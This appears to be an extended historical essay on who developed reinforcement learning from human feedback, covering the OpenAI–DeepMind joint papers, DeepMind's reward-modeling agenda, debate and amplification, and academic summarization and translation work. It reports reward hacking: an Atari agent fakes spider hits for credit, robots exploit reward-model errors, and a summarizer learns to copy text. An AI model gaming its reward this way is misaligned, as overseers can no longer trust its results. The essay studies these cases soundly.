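None of this amounts to a plan to train deep networks on human comparisons. Leike said in the 2019 interview that DeepMind had been building prototypes of reward modeling for "a number of years", but that work could have started in 2017 with the joint paper. The safety team was also very small when he applied, and DeepMind was still building it up. We think DeepMind had the skills and at least one person inclined to do this work, but we have little reason to believe that it had such a project.

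### The 2018 follow-up

The second joint paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), had more DeepMind authors than the first. Four of its six authors worked at DeepMind, including the first three listed. The other two, Geoffrey Irving and Amodei, worked at OpenAI. Christiano was not an author. He had meant to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018, so his attention had moved elsewhere.

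The 2018 paper addressed two weaknesses of the 2017 method. An agent that explores at random may never do anything worth comparing. Comparisons also provide little information, at most about one bit each. A person who spends three to five seconds on each comparison can make roughly 700 to 1,200 an hour, but many of the answers are predictable, so Ibarz and colleagues estimated the total at a few hundred bits an hour.

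To solve this, they first trained the agent to imitate a person's demonstrations of the game, then improved it through comparisons, using a reward model much like the one from 2017. In some versions, the software also generated extra comparisons that always ranked the person's play above the agent's early attempts.

The researchers tested this on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons per game. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of them. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. Agents without demonstrations made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration.

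A program supplied most of the judgments. When people judged instead, the results were usually similar, but they were clearly worse in three games and better in only one. The worse results arose partly because people tried to help by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. The agent then got stuck repeating that behavior instead of going further.

The paper also examined more closely what happens when feedback stops. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In three games, the new agents did much worse than agents whose reward models kept learning. The new agents' predicted reward rose while their actual score fell. In the game Hero, for example, a player earns points by shooting spiders. Leike said in the 2019 interview that the agent learned to stand next to a spider, start to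 shoot, and turn away. The reward model still gave it credit for a hit, so it could keep repeating the trick. When feedback continued, people could mark such tricks as bad soon after they appeared, and the researchers saw no lasting cases.

The changes to the method are better evidence than the scores of what DeepMind could have done alone. The team replaced the 2017 learning algorithm with a quite different type. It also stopped using disagreement to choose which clips to ask about, a method that did no better than random choice and slowed down the updates. The system still worked, which suggests that the 2017 result did not depend on a particular combination of techniques that only one group would have found, and that a laboratory starting independently could have succeeded with different choices.

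The paper also shows that a team of mostly DeepMind staff could carry out the whole procedure without Christiano. But it is not independent evidence. Ibarz and colleagues call the 2017 paper the "direct predecessor" of their work, three people co-wrote both papers, and the team already knew that the approach worked. Amodei and Irving may also have contributed a great deal.

### The arithmetic of shared credit

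A joint paper could come from two laboratories that could each have done the work alone, from two that needed each other, or from one that led while the other helped. OpenAI's counterfactual contribution would be very different in each case.

Suppose, for illustration, that without either laboratory somebody else would have produced the June 2017 result in June 2019. OpenAI and DeepMind together would then have brought it forward by 24 months. OpenAI's counterfactual contribution is those 24 months minus the months DeepMind would have saved alone. If DeepMind alone would have finished in December 2017, it would have saved 18 months, which leaves 6 for OpenAI. If OpenAI alone would have finished in September 2017, it would have saved 21, which leaves 3 for DeepMind. The two contributions add up to only 9 months, although the laboratories together saved 24.

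If neither laboratory could have done the work without the other, they are like the two co-founders. Removing either one would lose all 24 months, so their contributions sum to 48. The figures need not add up to the actual total, because each assumes that a different laboratory is missing.

People who want shares that do add up often use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. It imagines the partners joining one at a time, credits each with what it adds on arrival, and averages over every possible order. With two partners there are only two orders. If v(O) is the number of months OpenAI would save alone, v(D) the number DeepMind would save alone, and v(O,D) the number they save together, OpenAI's share is

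$$\phi_O = \tfrac{1}{2}\,v(O) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[v(O,D) - v(D)\big]$$

The first term covers the order in which OpenAI comes first, and the second covers the order in which OpenAI joins after DeepMind. With the figures above, OpenAI's share is half of 21 plus half of 6, or 13.5 months, and DeepMind's share is the remaining 10.5 months. The table gives the results for this case and three simpler ones.

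| Story | Months saved by OpenAI alone | Months saved by DeepMind alone | OpenAI's counterfactual contribution | DeepMind's counterfactual contribution | Shapley shares (OpenAI, DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either would have sufficed | 24 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 12, 12 |
| Both were necessary | 0 | 0 | 24 | 24 | 12, 12 |
| Only OpenAI could have done it alone | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24, 0 |
| Each alone would have been somewhat late | 21 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 13.5, 10.5 |

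The Shapley value is the wrong tool for estimating what would have happened without OpenAI, though it is a reasonable way to divide a prize. It credits each laboratory with 12 months both when either alone would have sufficed and when both were necessary. Without OpenAI, the result would have arrived on time in the first case and two years late in the second.

An even split of authors, with three from each laboratory, has the same problem. It may be a fair guide to credit, but OpenAI's counterfactual contribution depends only on what DeepMind and everyone else would have done without OpenAI.

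### What co-authorship can show

We think the least likely explanation is that both laboratories were necessary. Neither had a tool, a dataset or a machine that the other lacked, and the computing was cheap. The partnership may have given the researchers the confidence to try something that one of them expected to fail. But Christiano had been interested in the approach for two years and had a manager who supported the project, so he would probably have gone ahead without DeepMind.

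It is harder to tell whether DeepMind would have produced the result at about the same time without OpenAI or taken much longer. The order of authors and Christiano's account both suggest that OpenAI initiated the work. Leike's memory of having reached the same conclusion independently suggests that DeepMind would not have taken much longer, as does the ease with which a DeepMind-led team later rebuilt the system around a different algorithm. We give more weight to the author order and Christiano's account, because the contemporary evidence shows that OpenAI had a project when DeepMind's team was new and very small.

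The answer also depends on what OpenAI's researchers would have done if OpenAI had not existed. The joint paper suggests that little would have changed if Christiano and Amodei had worked somewhere else. They were already collaborating with people at another company who shared their interest, and they could have done so from Google or a university, or joined DeepMind themselves. The 2017 result might then have come out within months of its actual date.

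If OpenAI's researchers had not done the work, DeepMind would have been without the person who had thought about the approach longest and the person who insisted on human judges. Leike, Martic and Legg would have had to begin on their own, when most of the field considered the idea impractical. We think they would probably have succeeded, since Leike was already interested in the problem and DeepMind had the necessary expertise. The follow-up appeared 17 months after the first paper, which gives a rough idea of how long the work takes. But that team had a working method to build on, and neither paper gives any evidence of when DeepMind would have decided to start.

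Later work cannot easily fill this gap. DeepMind's researchers had no reason to repeat a result they had already published with OpenAI, and everything they did afterward with human comparisons drew on what they had learned from that collaboration.

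## Was DeepMind's 2018 reward-modeling agenda an independent effort?

DeepMind's researchers set out their own program for learning from human feedback in November 2018, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. All six authors worked at DeepMind, one of them as an intern. But three (Leike, Martic and Legg) had also written the 2017 paper with OpenAI, and the most ambitious part of the program closely resembled proposals that OpenAI's researchers had already published. The experiments that followed, up to 2020, were more independent because they did not involve OpenAI's researchers, but they still used games and robots while OpenAI moved to language models.

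### Separating the goal from the behavior

Leike and colleagues split the problem of making an agent do what its user wants between a reward model, which learns what the user wants (the "What?"), and the agent, which learns how to achieve it (the "How?"). The 2017 system already worked this way, but Leike and colleagues made the separation a principle and gave reasons for it. Engineers can swap in a better learning algorithm, and if the agent misbehaves, they can check whether it learned the wrong goal or failed to achieve the right one.

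The approach assumes that a system can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. Most people can learn each other's intentions this well, and neural networks had already learned concepts that nobody can define precisely, such as what makes a picture look like a cat and not a dog. Leike and colleagues conceded that the second assumption fails for yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it. They thought it would hold if the user also asked for an explanation, because checking an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

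They expected five main challenges and discussed ten possible remedies, most of which address several challenges. The table gives an example for each challenge.

| Challenge | The problem | A possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | A complex goal may take more judgments than anyone can afford | Learn from existing video and text |
| Feedback distribution | The agent reaches situations unlike those people have judged | Have the reward model estimate its own uncertainty and ask for help |
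| Reward hacking | The agent finds behavior that scores well but that nobody wanted | Keep collecting feedback during training |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Some mistakes are too costly to make even once | Ask about hypothetical outcomes in advance, or block certain actions |
| Reward-result gap | The agent performs badly even with a correct reward | Adapt the reward to the agent's weaknesses |

Some of these remedies would need a large budget. Leike and colleagues estimated that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours, would cost around $50 million. They stressed that the agenda was a list of questions to investigate and might not succeed. Their main evidence on reward hacking came from the joint Atari work.

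### Judging a novel with help

Some work is too long or too technical for a person to judge alone. For such cases Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modeling, which trains simpler systems to help the person judge and then uses their help to train a more capable system. One of their examples is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading two novels to compare them could take a person days, so collecting thousands of comparisons would be hopeless. Following the procedure that Leike described to the Future of Life Institute in 2019, training could go like this:

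1. The user decides what makes a novel good, such as its plot, characters, prose and spelling, and plans a helper to report on each.
2. The user asks whether a person could judge each helper's work. Spelling corrections are easy to check. A summary of the whole plot is not, so the plot helper needs a helper of its own, which summarizes single chapters.
3. Training starts at the bottom. People read a chapter, compare two summaries of it and pick the better one, as in ordinary reward modeling.
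4. The chapter summaries then help people to judge summaries of the whole plot, and their judgments train the plot helper.
5. The main system writes two novels. The user reads the helpers' reports on both and picks the better novel, and a reward model learns from many such choices.

The final reward model learns to predict how the people and their helpers would together judge a novel, so it can score new novels without consulting them each time.

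The list in the first step has to be complete. If no helper checks for originality, for example, the system may write novels with copied plots that do well on everything else. Errors may also build up from one level to the next. If five helpers each give an accurate report 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, all five reports will be accurate only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the time. Leike and colleagues hoped that extra helpers trained to look for mistakes could counteract this, but left the question open.

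Leike said in December 2019 that recursion was "only in the idea stage" and that DeepMind had not done much work on how errors accumulate. A good test needed a task that people could not judge unaided but the systems of the time could learn. He considered chess, where a helper would color the threatened squares so that an amateur could recognize checkmate. But machines already played chess well, so he thought the result would not impress anyone and that easier experiments could answer the same questions.

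### What the agenda took from OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers had published two proposals for the same problem earlier in 2018. In May, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Its central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth.

One of their examples is about counting prime numbers. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She must give a count for each half of the range, and claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Her opponent, Bob, objects to the upper half. Alice splits that half again, and Bob keeps choosing the part with the false count until Alice has to claim that 15 is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 times 5. For a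 range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 rounds instead of a million checks.

Irving and colleagues tested a much simpler debate, in which two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a program acting as the judge. With six pixels, the debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The other proposal, iterated amplification, came out in October, a month before DeepMind's agenda. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, passing these to copies of an AI system and combining the answers. The system then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes the copies more capable, so the person can use them to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

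Leike and colleagues illustrated this kind of reasoning by asking how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A person could estimate the number by asking how many people live there, how many pineapples each eats in a year and how long shops store them. If the answers are six million people, two pineapples and two weeks, the estimate is about 460,000.

The amplification experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and used a program in place of a person. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved questions.

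All three methods use easier judgments to reach one that is too hard for a person to make alone. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike later grouped them as "scalable oversight", meaning the use of AI to help people evaluate difficult tasks. They differ in what the person and the AI do. To train a system to write novels with the 2018 form of amplification, a person would divide up the writing. With recursive reward modeling, the person would divide up only the reviewing, and the system could write the novel in any way. In a debate, two systems would argue over which novel is better and quote passages to the person judging.

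Amplification and recursive reward modeling differ less than this suggests. In their paper on amplification, Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to involve learning a reward function from the person and the AI helpers, then training the system to maximize it. Recursive reward modeling does almost exactly this.

DeepMind's researchers did not hide the connection. Leike and colleagues called their method an instance of iterated amplification that uses reward modeling instead of imitation. They also credited the debate paper with a comparison to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. If x is a proposed solution and φ a check that the user can carry out, ordinary reward modeling and the next level of recursion correspond to

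$$\exists x.\ \varphi(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists x\, \forall y.\ \varphi(x,y)$$

The formula on the left means that some solution passes the check. For example, the solution might be a route that visits every point in a network exactly once and returns to the start. Finding such a route can take extremely long, but checking a proposed one is quick. The formula on the right means that some solution passes the check whatever the response y. In a debate, y is an opponent's rebuttal, and in recursive reward modeling it is the helper's contribution. Each further round of debate or level of recursion adds another symbol to the chain and, at least in theory, allows harder problems to be solved.

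Leike and colleagues also thanked Christiano, Irving and Amodei for detailed feedback, but they thanked nearly forty people in all, so this alone is weak evidence against the agenda's independence.

*New safety research agenda* (Vika, 2018) announced the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, where commenter Wei Dai asked whether the proposal was a subset of Christiano's. Later in the discussion, Dai objected that an earlier post by Christiano had already proposed applying reward modeling recursively. The objection seems right about the basic idea, but Leike and colleagues mainly claimed to have brought existing work together and to have described the challenges and remedies in much more detail.

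The recursive part of the agenda was therefore not independent, but this does not show that the idea needed OpenAI as an organization. Developing it took no large models or expensive experiments, and Christiano was interested in alignment before he worked there. He would probably have published something similar from a university or from DeepMind. If he had left the field, DeepMind might still have had a reward-modeling agenda in 2018, but probably without recursion.

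### From the agenda to experiments

DeepMind had begun to test the separation of goal from behavior before the agenda appeared. In June 2018, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained an agent to move colored blocks around a grid, following instructions in a simple formal language, such as to put a red circle directly above a blue square. The reward model learned to tell examples of correctly completed instructions from the agent's own attempts, rather than learning from comparisons.

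This causes a problem once the agent improves, because many of its attempts are then correct and the reward model learns to reject them. The researchers got the best results by discarding the 75% of attempts that the reward model rated highest and using only the rest as examples of failure. The agent then carried out 99.5% of the instructions about positions, and did as well on instructions it had not seen in training.

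In a harder version, the agent had to form shapes such as an L made of red blocks. Nobody wrote a reward function for this, so the researchers judged the results by eye and found 58% correct. The agent succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks on the grid but only 24% of the time with eight, because the extra blocks got in its way.

In the experiment most important to the agenda, the researchers changed the rules after training so that the agent could no longer move red squares. Its success rate on instructions that mentioned them fell from 98% to 52%. The researchers then trained the agent further against the old reward model, without new examples, and its success rate rose to 69.3%. The learned goal could therefore be used to partly restore the agent's performance under the new rules. Leike and colleagues cited this work to argue that goals may carry over to new situations better than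 behavior does. However, a program had generated the examples of completed instructions, so the study provides little evidence about learning from people.

In December 2019, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, took on the challenge of unacceptable outcomes. Reddy was a student at the University of California, Berkeley, who did the work as an intern at DeepMind, and Leike and Legg were co-authors. Their system first explores at random to learn how its surroundings work. It then invents behavior that it has never carried out and asks the user to label each moment as good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for four kinds of behavior:

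- behavior on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- behavior that the reward model scores highly, in case it is wrong
- behavior that the reward model considers bad, to collect more examples of danger
- behavior unlike anything that the user has labeled before

In a simple navigation task, the reward model learned to recognize every unsafe state, and the finished agent never entered one. Agents trained with earlier methods failed 75% of the time. The new method also did at least twice as well as the earlier ones when the agent started from unfamiliar positions, including in a car-racing game. Leike and colleagues had warned in the agenda that generating realistic scenes the agent had never visited might be very difficult, so this was progress on one of their remedies. But programs again simulated the users.

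In DeepMind's robotics paper *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019) had people watch a video of a robot arm and draw a curve showing how close it was to finishing its task at each moment. One person could annotate hundreds of frames a minute this way. Leike had wished for something similar when he spoke to Wiblin and Harris, suggesting that people might prefer to mark the good and bad parts of a video instead of choosing between two clips.

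Annotators agreed on which moments in a video were better than others but not on how high to draw the reward curve, so the researchers trained the reward model mainly to rank pairs of frames from the same video. This makes the method closer to learning from comparisons than it first appears. About 600 to 1,200 annotated videos per task were enough to train a reward model. The model then scored a much larger set of old recordings, including some of other tasks, and the robot learned from these without further practice.

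The robot lifted blocks in 80% of trials and stacked them in 60%. With objects it had never seen, the figures were 50% and 40%. Early versions often exploited errors in the reward model, so the team annotated the episodes where this happened and retrained, usually two or three times. In a separate experiment, a person kept refining the reward while the robot practiced plugging in a USB stick, and within eight hours the robot succeeded more than 80% of the time.

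DeepMind was also using reward modeling in more complex simulations by the end of 2019. Leike told the Future of Life Institute that his team was training agents to follow natural-language instructions in three-dimensional worlds, which he considered much harder than Atari games. He said reward modeling had handled every problem they had tried, and he was surprised by how far it had scaled.

### Would the program have gone ahead alone?

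Once DeepMind had such a program, it could clearly run it without OpenAI. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, described the agenda as a direction that DeepMind's safety team was pursuing, and by 2019 Leike led one of three subteams in DeepMind's technical safety group. He had told Wiblin and Harris that he wanted the two laboratories to work more closely, but joint papers seem to have stopped after 2018. ML Anthology, a catalog of machine learning papers, lists four papers by Leike between the joint Atari paper and his first with OpenAI, and none was co-written with the OpenAI researchers from the joint papers.

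The robotics work is the best evidence that DeepMind had reasons of its own to learn rewards from people. None of its 16 authors had helped write the 2017 paper or the agenda. They needed learned rewards because a physical robot has no game score to maximize. Cabi and colleagues mentioned the 2017 paper only as one of several earlier works on preferences, and traced the use of human preferences in interactive systems to computer graphics research. Nando de Freitas, one of the authors, had co-written some of that research in 2007 and 2010, well before OpenAI existed.

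If this team would have built its system without the 2017 paper, DeepMind would have had something close to the deep reinforcement learning result by September 2019, about 27 months after the actual date. Whether it would have done so is very uncertain, because the team probably knew about the joint work long before publishing its own. It worked at the same company as Leike, and Leike and colleagues thanked Cabi, among others, for feedback on the agenda. Still, the team was a robotics group with its own experience of preference learning, so it needed the example less than most groups would have.

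The evidence is much weaker on whether DeepMind would have started its safety program in 2018 without OpenAI. Every part of that program came after the joint paper, and Leike's earlier interest in the problem does not show when the program would have started otherwise.

The record suggests that DeepMind was not heading toward OpenAI's work on language models. Leike and colleagues included examples about novels and research papers in the agenda and discussed natural language as a way to give instructions and feedback, but none of the published experiments trained a system to write text. Leike said in 2019 that DeepMind focused on agents that act in the world, while much of the discussion at OpenAI was about answering questions and fine-tuning language models. He thought that people would want agents and that researchers should not restrict themselves to systems that answer questions.

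The DeepMind team's focus on games and simulated worlds might have been partly a division of labor with OpenAI. Irving worked on both OpenAI's language models and the joint Atari paper, so DeepMind's team probably knew what OpenAI was doing and had less reason to duplicate it. But Leike's stated reasons were about which systems people would build, and he would have had the same reasons if OpenAI had not existed. His team would probably have kept that focus for at least as long, and someone else at DeepMind would have had to apply reward modeling to language.

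Leike moved to OpenAI and Irving moved to DeepMind, so it is hard to tell where the agenda would have led otherwise. By 2022 Irving was leading DeepMind's scalable alignment team, according to AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), and had co-written DeepMind's work on language models that support their answers with quotations. Someone who had worked at OpenAI therefore led DeepMind's later use of human feedback on language.

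## Were academics applying human judgments to language at the same time?

Academics were training systems to produce text using human judgments at the same time as OpenAI, and in translation they published first. On 3 September 2019, while DeepMind's researchers were still working with games and robots, a group in Germany and Israel published a summarizer trained by reinforcement learning, using a reward model built on human ratings. OpenAI announced its own language result (Ziegler and colleagues) 16 days later. The academic system was much narrower, because its reinforcement learning only chose which sentences to use, whereas OpenAI trained a general-purpose language model to write every word.

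### Two papers in September 2019

Researchers usually scored automatic summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Many also used ROUGE as the reward in reinforcement learning. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared ROUGE scores with people's ratings of 2,500 summaries and found that people did not rate more than half of the high-scoring summaries as good.

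The group, from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University, replaced ROUGE with a reward model. They trained it on existing ratings from an earlier project, in which crowd workers had rated five summaries of each of 500 news articles. Böhm and colleagues tried fitting the model directly to the average ratings, and also tried converting the ratings into comparisons between pairs of summaries and using the Bradley-Terry formula. The comparisons, of which there were up to ten per article and 5,000 in total, generally worked better. The best reward model used BERT, a Google language model that represents text well but is not designed to write it. This reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings, compared with 0.29 for a standard version of ROUGE.

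Böhm and colleagues then used the reward model to train two summarizers. One copies whole sentences from the article and is trained from scratch for each article. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two leading systems. The researchers also added a small bonus for choosing any of the article's first three sentences, so the reward was not entirely learned.

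The other summarizer picks out sentences and passes them to a separate network that rewrites them. It provides a cleaner test because the group trained the same system once with ROUGE and once with the learned reward. Three people rated both versions on 20 articles. The learned-reward version won on 15 articles and the ROUGE version on 3, with 2 ties. The test was small, but a split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time if the two rewards were equally good.

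Even here, the learned reward affected only the choice of sentences. The network that rewrote them had learned from ordinary examples, and the group left it unchanged. It sometimes got the facts wrong. In one article the boxer Manny Pacquiao promised to be on time, and the summary attributed the promise to his opponent.

Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Paid labelers saw four possible texts at a time and chose the best. Two of the tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a cheerful style and the other in a vividly descriptive style. About 5,000 choices were enough to train the model for each style, and labelers preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description.

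OpenAI also trained the model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts, using up to 60,000 human choices for each. The model copied whole sentences 98% of the time for news and 71% of the time for Reddit. It had learned something about where to copy from, since it usually skipped greetings such as "hello" at the start of a post. But labelers slightly preferred a trivial method that copies the first three sentences of the text to the model's summaries.

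OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that the researchers had asked labelers only to make sure that summaries were accurate, and a model can easily be accurate by copying the original text. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries from each source and found that 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones were accurate, compared with 19 and 8 for a model trained only on human-written summaries. They also suspected that some labelers checked for copying because it was quick. Labelers preferred the model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, which the researchers treated as a warning sign.

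| | Böhm and colleagues | Ziegler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | Existing ratings of 2,500 summaries | 5,000 to 60,000 new choices among four texts |
| How they fitted the reward model | To ratings, or to pairs derived from them | To the labelers' choices |
| Language model | BERT, unchanged, inside the reward model | GPT-2, further trained both to judge and to write |
| What reinforcement learning controlled | Which sentences to use | Every word |
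| Main human evaluations | 20 and 30 articles | 1,024 texts for each comparison of models |

On news articles, OpenAI's model therefore ended up doing much the same thing as the Darmstadt group's simpler summarizer. The important difference is that OpenAI's procedure could be used for more tasks. OpenAI used it for both style and summaries, and it didn't require existing sentences to choose from. Böhm and colleagues expected their idea to help with translation and dialogue too, but they would have needed a different system for each.

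Neither group could have taken the result from the other. OpenAI had begun its work in 2018, and Böhm and colleagues presented theirs at a conference in Hong Kong in November 2019, so reviewers had probably seen it well before September. Ziegler and colleagues called the Darmstadt paper "concurrent work". They seem right to describe it as a more detailed study of news summaries, and their own as more general and larger in scale.

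### What the Darmstadt group knew

Böhm and colleagues do not cite the 2017 joint paper from OpenAI and DeepMind (Christiano and colleagues), or any other paper from OpenAI. But the group's earlier papers show that it knew the joint work well, so the missing citations are not good evidence that it reached the method without any help from OpenAI.

Three of the six authors had written *APRIL* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018), a different system from the Paris group's 2012 method of the same name. It summarizes sets of news articles on one topic. A user compares pairs of summaries, the system fits a ranking to the answers with the Bradley-Terry formula, and a reinforcement learning agent looks for a summary that would rank highly. With 10 comparisons, it usually did about as well as, or better than, an older method with 100.

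The judge in these experiments was a program that chose summaries with higher ROUGE scores, and some versions of it were designed to make mistakes. Seven people then read finished summaries on three topics, and all of them preferred APRIL's to the older method's every time. But the system had learned to write those summaries from the program's choices, so this is not evidence that it could learn from people.

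APRIL came out in August 2018, 14 months after the joint paper, which it cites in one sentence as an example of learning from preferences. The same sentence cites the 2016 method from Darmstadt (Wirth and colleagues). APRIL also tries a learning algorithm used in that method and thanks Wirth and Fürnkranz for their comments, so the researchers could have learned the approach from colleagues at their own university.

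By the summer of 2019 they had studied the joint work more closely. *Preference-based Interactive Multi-Document Summarisation* (Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2019) described the joint paper's finding that people compare more consistently than they score, and discussed the 2018 follow-up on Atari games. Another 2019 paper from the group, *Reward Learning for Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Extractive Document Summarisation*, also cited the follow-up, but learned a reward from ROUGE scores instead of people. Böhm and colleagues described their own work as a similar idea with human ratings.

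The September paper is therefore only partly independent, because it drew on OpenAI and DeepMind's demonstration that deep networks could learn a reward from human comparisons. However, almost everything it used came from elsewhere, including the formula, the ratings, the language model and the summarizers. The group also had a strong reason to try the idea, since Gao and colleagues noted that researchers already saw the quality of the reward as the bottleneck in this kind of summarization. It seems more likely than not that the group would have written a similar paper without OpenAI, though perhaps not as soon.

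### Translation came earlier

Academics had built a system of this kind before the Darmstadt summarizer. In May 2018, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler used human judgments to improve a neural network that translated from German to English, in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. "Bandit feedback" means that a person judges the translation they are shown without supplying a correct one.

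In an earlier project, the group, at Heidelberg University, had tried to learn from 148,000 ratings that users of an online shop had given to translated product titles. This failed, and the researchers suspected that the ratings were too unreliable. They therefore asked 16 students to rate 800 translations on a five-point scale, and another 14 to compare the same translations in pairs.

People agreed with each other about equally well when rating as when comparing. Agreement on the ratings improved once the researchers corrected for some people being stricter than others, and the corrected ratings also produced a better reward model than the comparisons did. Böhm and colleagues found the opposite a year later with summaries. The advantage of comparisons seems to depend on the task, so starting from ratings would not necessarily have held the field back.

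The translation network had already learned from 5.9 million pairs of sentences, mostly unlike the TED talks it now had to translate. Kreutzer and colleagues measured the improvement with BLEU, which scores a translation by its overlap with one written by a person. The table shows the network's score after each kind of training.

| Training on the new material | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0 |
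| Directly on the 800 rated translations | 27.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model fitted to comparisons | 27.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model fitted to ratings | 28.1 |

The reward model helped because it could score new translations, so the network could learn from far more than the 800 that people had rated. The gain of 1.1 points is modest, and it did not come from the 800 judgments alone, because about 80% of the reward model's training used 90,000 translations that a program had scored. The researchers also did not ask people whether the final translations were better.

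Even so, this paper meets more of the requirements for the language result than the Darmstadt one. The network had learned from a large body of text, people supplied judgments, a neural reward model learned from them, and reinforcement learning affected every word. Academics therefore met the requirements, read loosely, 16 months before OpenAI. They did not meet them on a strict reading, because a network that can only translate is not a general language model, and much of OpenAI's result was that a single model could learn quite different tasks in this way.

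Kreutzer and colleagues credited the joint paper for their method of learning from comparisons. Their version that used ratings was more successful and did not need that method. They cited TAMER, a 2009 academic method, alongside the joint paper as earlier work that learned a reward from people. The Heidelberg researchers had also been training language systems on simulated feedback, including preferences, since 2016. Human feedback was an obvious next step for them, so this work probably depended very little on OpenAI.

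### The penalty for drifting from the original model

OpenAI's method also relied on academic work for the penalty that keeps a language model close to its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues credited the penalty to two papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. The earlier one, *Sequence Tutor* (2016), appeared seven months before the joint paper. *Sequence Tutor* starts with a network that has learned to produce sequences by imitation, then uses reinforcement learning to give the sequences another desired property. Its rewards included rules from music theory.

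The new model, q, should earn a high reward r but stay close to the original model, p. *Sequence Tutor* has it maximize

$$L(q) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}[r]}{c} - D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The first term is the average reward divided by a constant, c. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it is the logarithm of how many times more likely a text has become, averaged over everything the new model writes. Multiplying the expression by c gives the average reward minus c times the divergence. This is the average of OpenAI's formula, with c in place of β, so the mathematics was available before OpenAI needed it. *Sequence Tutor* took it from control theory, where researchers had studied such problems since at least 2007.

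To see what the penalty does, suppose the original model writes a dull sentence 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time. The reward is 0 for the dull sentence and 1 for the cheerful one, and β is 0.5.

- A model that doesn't change earns 0.1 on average and pays no penalty.
- A model that always writes the cheerful sentence earns 1. That sentence is now ten times more likely, so the penalty is 0.5 × ln(10), or about 1.15, which leaves −0.15.
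- A model that writes the cheerful sentence about 45% of the time does best, with a total of about 0.25.

In general, the best model multiplies the original probability of each answer y to a prompt x by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here ρ is again the original model. A smaller β gives the reward more weight. With β at 0.1, the best model in the example would write the cheerful sentence more than 99.9% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit posts. For the style tasks, they adjusted β during training to keep the divergence at a chosen level.

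The penalty also preserves some variety in what the model writes. In the style tasks, labelers judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. When Ziegler and colleagues removed it in a test that rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

A programming error showed how well the penalty preserved fluency. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced nonsense, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model kept writing natural language. Labelers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model, now rewarded for low ratings, learned to write only that.

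Other groups dealt with drift in their own ways. Kreutzer and colleagues sampled cautiously from their network, so its translations stayed close to the kind the reward model had been trained on. Böhm and colleagues mostly avoided drift because their system picked sentences from a newspaper and so could not produce gibberish. But a model that writes freely needs something like the penalty, and another laboratory could have used it just as easily.

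Jaques and colleagues had applied it to dialogue by the end of June 2019, less than three months before OpenAI's paper. They took recorded conversations between people and chatbots, derived several rewards from people's implicit reactions, and trained new chatbots on the recordings. They tested these chatbots in live conversations with people and found a significant improvement over earlier methods. This was reinforcement learning on human preferences for open-ended conversation, which is closer to an assistant's work than summarizing is. But the researchers calculated the rewards from the recordings instead of asking people for judgments and training a reward model to predict them.

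### OpenAI's second attempt

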